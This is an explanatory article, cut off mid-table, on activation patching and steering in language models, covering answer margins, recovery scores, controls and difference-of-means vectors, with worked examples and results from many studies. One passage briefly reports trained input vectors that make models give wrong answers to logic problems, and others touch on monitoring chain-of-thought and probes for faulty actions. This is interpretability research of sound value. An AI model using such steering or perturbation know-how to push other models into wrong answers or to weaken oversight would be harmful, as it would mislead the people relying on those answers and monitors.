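# Activation patching and bidirectional steering: transferring decision signals between prompts and answer formats in language models

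## Hidden states, answer probabilities and the idea of a decision signal

Activation patching and steering are two ways to change a language model's answer without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Both edit the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while it runs. In activation patching, a researcher saves part of the internal state from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the internal state and chooses its strength and sign. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

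*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a browser tool that lets non-specialists try patching. In one example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the user copies in the internal state that the model held on the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion changes to "Paris".

Making such an edit is easier than interpreting it. When a model switches from "B" to "A" after an edit, the edit may have transferred a decision about the question, or it may only have made the letter A more likely. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Both techniques need access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights and roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest systems.

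### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, and a researcher could read or overwrite any of them.

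Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: for a given position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what they hold, and adds the result to the position's vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

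h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Because layers only add, the hidden state at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. This running sum is the residual stream. It also explains why an edit in the middle of the network can reach the output: whatever a researcher writes in at layer 20 stays in the sum for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

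Each position in the prompt can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model computes a prediction at every position, but the first token of the reply comes from the prediction at the last one. Many experiments intervene there for this reason. However, the answer may already have been computed at an earlier position, and it may be that an attention head only copies it to the last one.

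*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the final step, the unembedding, in which the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Lincroft and colleagues' tool can apply the unembedding early, to states in the middle of the network. For the Eiffel Tower state, it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state still produced "Paris", which suggests that the vector held something other than the answer word itself.

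### The answer margin

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. For a question with two candidate answers, the useful difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. This is the answer margin. Call it m, for Yes minus No. If we consider only those two tokens, then

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of −2 gives a probability of 0.12, 0 gives 0.50, +1 gives 0.73 and +3 gives 0.95. These are shares of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The model may also put some probability on other tokens, such as a lower-case "yes", and experimenters should check how much.

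Suppose an edit moves the margin from −2 to +1. The answer flips, and the probability of Yes rises by 61 percentage points. The same three-unit increase from a margin of +3 raises the probability by less than five points. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the margin, which they call the logit difference. It suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each component adds its own amount to the margin (rescaling aside). Unlike a count of flipped answers, the margin also captures shifts that are too small to flip an answer.

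A weakness of the margin is that it rises when "No" becomes less likely as well as when "Yes" becomes more likely. An edit that only damages the model's processing can push the two logits towards each other and take a margin of −4 to 0. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two prompts' margins that a patch closes. If the prompt that supplied the hidden state had a margin of +4, the score would be 0.5, and the edit would look like half a success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well.

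### One question in four formats

The correct answer to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" is yes, and a model can express this answer in several ways, depending on what the prompt asks for.

| Answer format | How the prompt ends | Correct answer | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Answer Yes or No. | Yes | no list |
| A/B | A. Yes, B. No | A | first |
| B/A | A. No, B. Yes | B | second |
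| Free text | Answer in a sentence. | The Danube is longer. | no list |

Every row expresses the same judgment, that what the question asks about is true, but the symbol for that judgment changes from row to row. The chosen option's position in the list also differs between the two lettered rows. A hidden state near the end of the prompt might carry the judgment, the symbol, the position, or all three. Here, "decision signal" means whatever in a hidden state determines which answer the model favours, as distinct from the symbol used to express it.

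Free-text answers are awkward to measure because two different answers, such as "The Danube is longer" and "The Rhine is longer", can begin with the same token. The first token then gives no usable margin between them. An experimenter has to score whole sentences, or supply the opening words and compare the logits for the first token that differs.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) describes multiple choice with lettered options as two tasks, finding the right answer and then outputting the letter that stands for it. A wrong letter can come from a failure at either task. The paper's experiments on two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, suggest that the models do the two tasks at different points in the prompt.

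Answer options usually appear in letter order, so each letter has a fixed position. A model may favour the letter A because the token is common in ordinary text, or it may favour a position, such as the last, because it is the most recent. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these two biases and points out that moving the correct answer around the list cannot separate them. Separating them requires listing the letters out of order, for instance with "B. Yes" above "A. No".

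For some models, accuracy depends heavily on where the correct option appears. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, and placed the correct option at each of the four positions in turn, keeping the letters in order. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 points across positions when the prompt included five solved examples, but by only 5.1 when it had no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. So the prompt produced a good part of that bias. GPT-5.2, a far larger model, varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points depending on the prompting method. Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models in Wong and colleagues' study, varied by a similar amount, 3.7 to 6.6 points.

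The answer symbol can obscure a model's judgment even when the prompt has no list of options. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) gave vision-language models questions about colour and material, asking about each pair once as "same?" and once as "different?". Consistent judgments would produce opposite answers to the two wordings, but the models gave the same word both times on 31.4% of the questions. Swapping the order of two lettered options changed 11.8% of the answers.

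Answer format affects judgment calls as well as factual questions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 48 scenarios in which an AI agent must either act or check with its user first, each in five equivalent formats. How often the model chose to act changed between formats by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that answered identical prompts less consistently also shifted more between formats, so some of that spread may be run-to-run noise. Still, a letter or a "Yes" is imperfect evidence of what the model has computed about the question.

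### Reading a state and showing that the model uses it

Researchers can look past the symbol by searching for the judgment directly in the hidden state. To do this, they train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on hidden states with known labels. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, for example for "this option is correct". Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

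Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses it for probes that detect a model's faulty actions, and defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two correct options scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct option scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

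AUROC suits multiple choice because the classes are uneven, which is why Wong and colleagues chose it. With one correct option in four, a classifier that labels every option incorrect is 75% accurate, but its AUROC is only 0.5. AUROC doesn't guard against a probe flexible enough to learn accidental patterns in its training data. To control for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and reporting how much better the probe trained on the real labels performs.

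Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output weights for these values are 0, 1 and 0. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first intermediate value perfectly recovers the sum of the first two numbers for any input. But changing that value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, because its output weight is 0.

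In trained networks, how well a probe can read information from a hidden state can also differ from how much that state affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the object positions flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from those positions with high accuracy, but replacing the states no longer affected the prediction. For language models, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that probes found the right answer about 97% of the time on questions where the model's own Yes or No was right about half the time.

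Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted that early probing work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe can find. Barez and colleagues now treat probes as a source of hypotheses that researchers should test by intervening.

### What moved, and where was the decision?

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses information in a hidden state by changing that state and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, something in the state affected the answer, but the four formats show why we can't yet tell what it was.

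Suppose the donor prompt, which supplies the hidden state, asks "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". The model answers A. The recipient prompt asks the same question about the Thames, which is shorter than the Rhine, so the correct answer is No. A researcher copies the hidden state at the last position from the donor to the recipient. The expected answer then depends on what that state encodes and on how the recipient prompt lists its options.

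| Recipient's options, in printed order | Answer before the patch | If the judgment "yes" moved | If the letter A moved | If "first in the list" moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | B | A | A | A |
| A. No, B. Yes | A | B | A | A |
| B. Yes, A. No | A | B | A | B |

When donor and recipient share a layout, as in the top row, all three explanations predict the same flip from B to A. An experiment that uses only a shared layout can therefore show a large effect even if it moved only a preference for a letter. Both of the other layouts are needed to tell the explanations apart. Real hidden states probably contain some of each ingredient, so the answer margin would fall somewhere between the values in the table.

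The location of the decision is uncertain for a different reason. If patching the last token's state at layer 20 changes the answer, the signal was present there by layer 20. But the model may have produced it at that layer, several layers earlier, or while reading the options, with an attention head later carrying it to the last token. So when a state moved from one prompt changes the answer in another, we still need to find out what was moved and where the model made the decision.

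## Copying a hidden state from one prompt into another

Activation patching requires three runs of the same model. For example, the donor prompt might ask whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and the recipient prompt whether the Thames is longer than the Rhine, with both listing their options as "A. Yes, B. No".

1. In the donor run, the researcher gives the model the donor prompt, saves its hidden states and records the answer margin.
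2. In the recipient run, the researcher gives the model the recipient prompt, changes nothing and records the margin as a baseline.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the recipient prompt again. When it reaches a chosen layer and position, the researcher replaces the hidden state there with the saved one from the donor run. The later layers then compute as usual, and the researcher records the new margin.

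One patched run tests one layer and one position. To find where a patch matters, researchers repeat the patched run for many combinations of layer and position, which is called a sweep. A full sweep needs one patched run for every hidden state in the prompt and produces a grid of effects.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) patched hidden states across the layers of models that had to follow a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied each state from a prompt whose number was on the other side of 5. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at the number's position flipped the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, on roughly four items in five. By layer 20, it had no effect. Copying the state at the last position flipped nearly every answer at layers 21 and 22. The result of the comparison therefore seems to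 form at the number's position and reach the end of the prompt several layers later.

A sweep over positions assumes that position 12 in one prompt corresponds to position 12 in the other. That assumption fails if "Danube" and "Thames" split into different numbers of tokens. Many studies avoid the problem by patching only the last position. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this problem as one reason for patching only there.

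The researcher also chooses how much of the state to copy. A full-state patch replaces the whole vector. A subspace patch replaces only its component along one or a few directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the new state is

h_new = h_recipient + (u·h_donor − u·h_recipient) u

where u·h is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along u. Everything perpendicular to u keeps its recipient value. This makes a subspace patch more specific, although one that works may not use the route the model normally takes. Researchers can also patch the output of a single attention head or MLP. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole hidden states and moving to smaller parts once the sweep has narrowed the search.

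### Two early versions

The method came to language-model research from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that splits the effect of a treatment into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of GPT-2 as the intermediate variables. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this change passed through one component, they kept the "nurse" prompt and set that component to the value it took in the "man" prompt. In a related test on pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small GPT-2 model was enough to match the effect of changing all of them.

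Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, copied hidden states between two runs of the same prompt. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts for 1,000 facts that it completed correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They then reran each prompt with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state from the first run, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the last position of the prompt, which they called unsurprising.

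### Measuring how far the answer moved

Written as a formula, the recovery score is

R = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

Each m is an answer margin. A score of 0 means that the margin didn't move, and 1 means that it reached the donor's value. Suppose the recipient's margin for Yes over No is −2 and the donor's is +3. The patch brings the recipient to +1. Then

R = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

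and the answer flips from No to Yes, because the margin has crossed zero.

When the two prompts swap roles and the patch stays at the same layer and position, the recipient's margin starts at +3, the donor's is −2, and the patched margin is +2. This gives R = (2 − 3)/(−2 − 3) = 0.2, and the answer remains Yes. The effect is still bidirectional, since the margin rose with one donor and fell with the other. Counting flipped answers would give one success and one failure, and would not show that the second patch moved the margin.

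Computing the same score from probabilities exaggerates the difference. The margins −2, +1 and +3 correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.73 and 0.95, so the first patch would score 0.73. The reverse patch lowers the probability of Yes only from 0.95 to 0.88, so it would score 0.09. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses the logit scale for its recovery scores because it varies more smoothly and gives more stable values.

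The score R is unstable when the two prompts have similar margins, because it divides by the difference between them. If the margins are 1.0 and 1.1, a shift of 0.3 gives R = 3, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) encountered this problem, and its main results instead report how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. Another option is to keep only pairs whose margins clearly differ. Thavarasa and Sukumar, who use the same formula for R, dropped every item for which the model answered any donor prompt incorrectly.

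*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that its scores describe the margin at the next token, and that the model's generated answer may stay the same even when the score is high.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Often only one of the two prompts produces the behaviour of interest. Researchers call it the clean prompt and the other one the corrupted prompt. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods can give very different results.

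Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B. The margin is +3 when both have their clean values and −2 when both have their corrupted ones. The researcher patches only A.

| How A and B combine | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Breaking A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the margin is +3 only if both are clean | stays at −2, R = 0 | falls to −2, R = 1 |
| OR: the margin is +3 if either is clean | rises to +3, R = 1 | stays at +3, R = 0 |
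| Sum: each contributes half the gap | rises to +0.5, R = 0.5 | falls to +0.5, R = 0.5 |

A researcher who only restores activations in the AND arrangement, or only breaks them in the OR arrangement, would conclude that A does nothing.

Both arrangements occur in real models. An attention head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND. Backup heads behave like an OR because they do little until another head fails, and then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so breaking the main component would reveal only about 30% of it. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for finding circuits (the sets of components behind a behaviour) rely on breaking components and so can't fully recover OR arrangements.

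*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tested restoring in transformers that learned from solved examples in the prompt which of two copying rules to apply. The researchers corrupted each prompt by relabelling every example under the other rule. Restoring the keys and values that one attention layer reads from the other positions brought accuracy on one of the rules back to its clean level. On its own, this result shows that those keys and values were sufficient, but not whether they were necessary.

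The scores of 0.6 and 0.2 in the river example can be read in the same way. When the researcher put the Thames state into the Danube run, the margin only fell to +2, so the states at all the other positions in that layer were enough to hold it there. If the researcher had copied all of those other states into the Thames run and left this one alone, R would have been 0.8. The one state closes 0.6 of the gap and the rest of the layer closes 0.8. These shares add up to more than 1, so they overlap, and the states combine more like an OR than a sum. It would be wrong to call this state necessary, even though copying it into the Thames run flips the answer.

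The terms "clean" and "corrupted" fit badly when the model is deciding between two real answers. Neither the Danube prompt nor the Thames prompt is a damaged version of the other. Copying a "no" state into a "yes" run both breaks "yes" and restores "no", so whether it tests necessity or sufficiency depends on which answer the researcher has in mind. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used 160 pairs of prompts that led Qwen3-4B to prefer either a short-term or a long-term option. The study patched in both directions and reported the results separately, because the model might not represent the two preferences symmetrically. It did not treat the two directions as tests of the necessity and sufficiency of one circuit.

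### Choosing the second prompt

Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, and patching from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it represents the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows what determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. For the river questions, patching between prompts about different rivers traces the judgment and everything that follows from it, including the letter. Tracing the letter separately would require prompts that keep the same river but swap the two options, so that the judgment stays fixed and only the letter changes.

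The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two methods that were standard at the time, adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, and swapping in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapped words. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have made a much stronger claim about where the model recalls facts.

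Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways largely unrelated to the missing fact, and they found some evidence in a smaller GPT-2 model, which completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified three heads that attend to the right name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the names were swapped, the heads kept the same attention pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide these three gave a recovery score of 1.04 with swapped names and 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever suitable replacements exist.

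The choice of which word to swap also affects the result. Most of the searches that changed only the second "John" found one or none of the three copying heads. Nearly all of those that changed only the first "John" and "Mary" found all three.

Overwriting a state with zeros doesn't require a second prompt, but it puts the network in a condition that may never occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' replies, offers this option and warns that the resulting effects can be artefacts.

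Zhang and Nanda also tested the choice of metric. The GPT-2 circuit contains heads that copy the right name and two heads that make it less likely. With swapped names, they found both of these opposing heads using the margin, but only one using the probability of the right name. That probability already averaged 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch that hurt the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, while the margin has no lower limit.

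Patching several layers at once can also inflate results. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared such windows with the summed effects of patching each layer separately, and found that the windows typically gave peaks at least 20% higher. A peak from a window is therefore evidence about its layers jointly, not about the middle layer.

### Checks on a patch that works

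If a patch moves the margin in the expected direction, the researcher still has to rule out several more mundane explanations before concluding that the donor state carried relevant information.

A self-patch checks for errors in the patching procedure. The researcher replaces a state with its own value from the same run, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output does change, the procedure is at fault, perhaps because of rounding or an edit to the wrong layer. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), which tested whether a symbolic operation carries over between domains, used four such checks for every real patch.

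A patch may damage the model without affecting the sign of the margin, because the margin compares only the two allowed answers. If a patch leaves Yes with a probability of 0.02 and No with 0.01, the margin is positive and the patch appears to have produced a Yes, although 97% of the probability has gone to other tokens. Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a flip only when the two allowed answers had a combined probability of at least 0.30. This threshold is a matter of judgment, and other studies set it higher.

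The two-direction test needs a further control, because damage can also look like a bidirectional effect. The test rules out a patch that adds a constant preference for Yes, since that patch raises the margin whichever prompt supplied the state. But a damaging patch that pulls margins towards zero would raise a margin of −4 and lower one of +4, just as a transferred decision would.

The usual control is a random patch of equal size. The researcher adds a random vector to the recipient's state, with the same length as the difference between the donor's state and the recipient's. If this moves the margin just as far, the size of the disturbance explains the effect. The study of symbolic operations ran 32 random patches for every real one and discarded the comparison unless the sizes matched to the last bit.

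A random patch is a weak control, however. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, with a typical cosine of 0.01 or 0.02. Outperforming a random patch shows that the content of the donor state matters, but not which content. A real hidden state from the wrong prompt is a stricter control. When Thavarasa and Sukumar copied in states from unrelated prompts of the same kind as the recipient, about 4% of answers flipped, compared with nearly all for the intended donors. The study of symbolic operations also included a patch that carried a different operation from the one requested.

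Another common control is to patch a site where patching shouldn't work, but this may also be weaker than it looks. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tested whether audio-language models use a speaker's intonation. Patching the answer position moved the output in both directions at layer 25 or 26, depending on the model, and had almost no effect at layer 1. The paper takes this to mean that swapping hidden states doesn't change the output by itself. But when two prompts end in the same words, their last positions start from the same vector and have had little chance to differ after one layer. Patching between two nearly identical states would have almost no effect in any case.

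A sweep over thousands of sites will turn up some large effects by luck, so a researcher who picks the best site and reports its effect on the same prompts will overstate it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* patched 33 cases in which the model's answer had changed and 33 control cases on matching questions. For one test, it chose the sites using some of the changed cases and measured the effect on others. Choosing only the candidate layers in advance is less strict, because the researcher can still pick the best layer and position within each case.

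### The last position at the final layer

Patching the last position's state after the final layer always succeeds. Only the unembedding is left at that point, and it computes the next-token logits from that state alone, so copying the state from the donor run reproduces the donor's logits. The patch just reads out the donor's answer a second time, and the recovery score is exactly 1 for any model, any question and any pair of prompts, even unrelated prompts. Meng and colleagues noted that this restoration happens "naturally".

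If the prompts line up token for token, copying the hidden states at every position in any one layer also reproduces the donor prompt's output, because the later layers then receive only the donor's states. A perfect score is therefore guaranteed at two extremes of a sweep and is uninformative there.

The problem gradually lessens towards earlier layers. A patched state contains the results of every layer before it, so patching it can restore an answer that was computed earlier. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's sweep of Gemma-3-4B, patches at the last position carried over the donor's answer word from layer 23 onwards, 11 layers before the end, whether or not the rule's condition held.

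Some late patches do more than copy, however. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained short sequences of vectors that, when placed before the prompt, made three models give wrong answers to logic problems. To find where the effect could be interrupted, Chen copied states from runs without these vectors into runs with them, leaving out the final layer because of the copying problem.

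| Model | Layer patched | R, last position only | R, all prompt positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

In two of the models, patching the last position had almost no effect even this close to the output. The remaining layers must have drawn the wrong answer from other positions again. Patching the whole prompt didn't bring the effect to 1 either, presumably because later layers could still read the added vectors. The depth at which the copied state determines the answer therefore differs between models and tasks, and it has to be measured in each experiment.

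### Deciding whether to ask an expert

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these precautions in one experiment. Models replied to each multiple-choice question with one of five digits, four for the answer options and one for consulting an expert. A correct answer earned one point, and consulting subtracted a stated amount. The seven models in the main experiment consulted on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials even when the deduction was larger than the point a correct expert answer would earn.

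To find which hidden states influence this choice, You and colleagues patched three of the models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-4-E4B, on 512 science questions. The donor and recipient prompts always contained the same question but differed in the terms of the consultation. For instance, only one prompt stated a cost, or one described the cost as a wait. The digit for consulting varied between questions, and the margin was its log probability minus that of the most likely answer digit. A decision counted as valid only if the five digits together had at least half of the probability.

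They patched the token that gives the cost and the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its reply. They chose one layer for each position by testing eight layers on 128 separate questions. For the reply position, they excluded the last tenth of the network to keep the patch away from the final layer. They then ran the patches on the 512 new questions without further adjustment. Each effect was the change in margin minus the change from a random patch of equal size, averaged over two assignments of digits to options. Self-patches served as a second control.

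A comparison passed if it met three conditions in both directions, with donor and recipient exchanged:

- the margin moved the same way as it had on the questions used to choose the site
- the 95% confidence interval excluded zero
- the result stayed significant (P ≤ 0.05) after correction for the number of tests

There were 36 comparisons, covering three models, two positions, three changes of terms, and two versions of the prompt wording and numbers. Testing each in both directions gave 72 tests. Eighteen of the 36 comparisons passed. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because the correction for multiple tests keeps the risk of even one false positive among the 72 at about 5%.

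Introducing a cost had a reproducible effect at both the cost token and the reply position in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Describing the cost as a wait had a reproducible effect only at the reply position, but in all three models. This may be because the cost token carries the amount, while the wording affects the reply through other tokens. The model could have combined the two by the time it reaches the reply position.

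The criterion concerns the direction and reliability of a shift, so with 512 questions even a small shift can meet it. The prompts themselves changed behaviour only modestly. Introducing a penalty of 0.1 points for consultation, which should have discouraged it, raised the rate of asking by 5.0 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.2 percentage points in SmolLM3-3B. In Gemma the rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A patch can transfer little when the two prompts have nearly the same effect, so some of the 18 failures may have occurred for that reason and not because the patched position was irrelevant.

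Gemma is also unusual in that its last 18 layers reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers, so from layer 23 onwards nothing reads the states at positions before the last one. Patching the cost token at these layers would have no effect, whatever its state contained.

The successful patches at the reply position are also ambiguous, because the donor and recipient prompts assigned digits to options in the same way. A patch that moved the margin may have transferred an inclination to consult the expert, or only a preference for the digit that stood for consulting. Averaging over two assignments doesn't separate these explanations, because the donor and recipient in each pair still use the same digit for consulting.

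## Adding a direction and reversing its sign

A patch comes from a single donor prompt, so it carries over that prompt's peculiarities as well as the decision. Steering tries to keep only what many prompts with the same answer have in common. The researcher averages hidden states over many prompts, turns the averages into one vector, and adds that vector to the hidden state of any new prompt or subtracts it. If the vector carries a decision, adding and subtracting it should move the answer in opposite directions.

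### The difference of two averages

In the most common recipe, the researcher picks a layer and a token position. They record the hidden states there for prompts that the model answers Yes and for prompts that it answers No, and average each set. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, the steering direction and the intervention are

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards No. The method is called difference of means or contrastive activation addition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a version that reads the last token of the input.

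The purpose of the subtraction is to remove everything except the decision. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part t that depends on the topic and a part that depends on the answer, +d for Yes and −d for No. Then

v = 2d + (average t over the Yes prompts − average t over the No prompts)

The bracketed term is zero only if the two sets match in everything but the answer. If all the Yes questions are about rivers and all the No questions are about mountains, v also contains the difference between rivers and mountains. If Yes is always option A, v also contains the difference between A and B, and adding v may favour A whatever A stands for.

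If a researcher adds αv after the last layer, the margin for Yes over No changes by α(w_Yes − w_No)·v, ignoring rescaling, where w_Yes and w_No are the unembedding vectors for the two tokens. Doubling α doubles this change, and reversing the sign of α reverses it exactly. If the researcher adds αv earlier, the remaining layers respond nonlinearly, so the change is proportional to α only when α is small.

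### One vector for every prompt

A full-state patch replaces the recipient's state with the donor's, which is the same as adding h_donor − h_recipient to the recipient's state. This vector is specific to one pair of prompts. Averaging these vectors over every pairing of a Yes donor with a No recipient gives the difference of means.

The steering vector is an average, so it doesn't adapt to the recipient's current state. Suppose No states have a value of −1 along some direction and Yes states have +1. A subspace patch from a Yes donor sets the value to +1 in any recipient. Steering with α = 1 adds 2, which moves a No state to +1 but a Yes state to +3, a value no natural state has. The researcher can also steer more strongly, for example with α = 10, while patching has no equivalent setting.

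A steered state may never occur in any ordinary run of the model, whereas a patched state did occur in some run, although not alongside the recipient's other states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) illustrates this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line between two answers moved the hidden states far from the surface that the study had fitted to natural ones. Steering along that surface produced outputs more like the model's ordinary ones.

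### A vector 77 times as long as the natural change

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared a working steering vector with the change the model makes by itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten examples of changing verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B ten English-to-Spanish translations. Each prompt ended with a new word. In the donor prompt, each example word was paired with its right answer. In the recipient prompt, the same answers were paired with the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The margin was the log probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative.

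The steering vector was a function vector, a relative of the difference of means. It averages the outputs of a few influential attention heads at the last token when the examples are correct. Shih and colleagues used separate prompts to choose a strength and a layer that worked well (block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama), then tested 64 new prompts per model.

Shih and colleagues first patched the last position at the chosen layer and at every later layer. Both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts, and the margin rose by an average of 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. This result was almost guaranteed because the patch included the final layer. They scored interventions relative to this patch, with a score of 1 meaning that an intervention moved the average margin as far as the patch did.

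Patching the chosen layer alone scored 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. Adding the steering vector once at the same layer scored 0.54 and 0.82. However, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between donor and recipient states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It scored only 0.007 and 0.017 when scaled down to the length of that typical difference.

The steering therefore didn't work by recreating the state that the model has at that layer when it performs the task. The one-layer patch may have failed because it was applied too early. The attention heads that supplied the vector are all in later layers than the one where Shih and colleagues added it, so at block 7 or 8 the last token may not yet have held much information about the task from the examples for the patch to transfer.

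A push this large might change the answer whatever its direction, so they also tried other vectors stretched to the same length.

| Vector added, all of equal length within a model | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Donor state minus recipient state, same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
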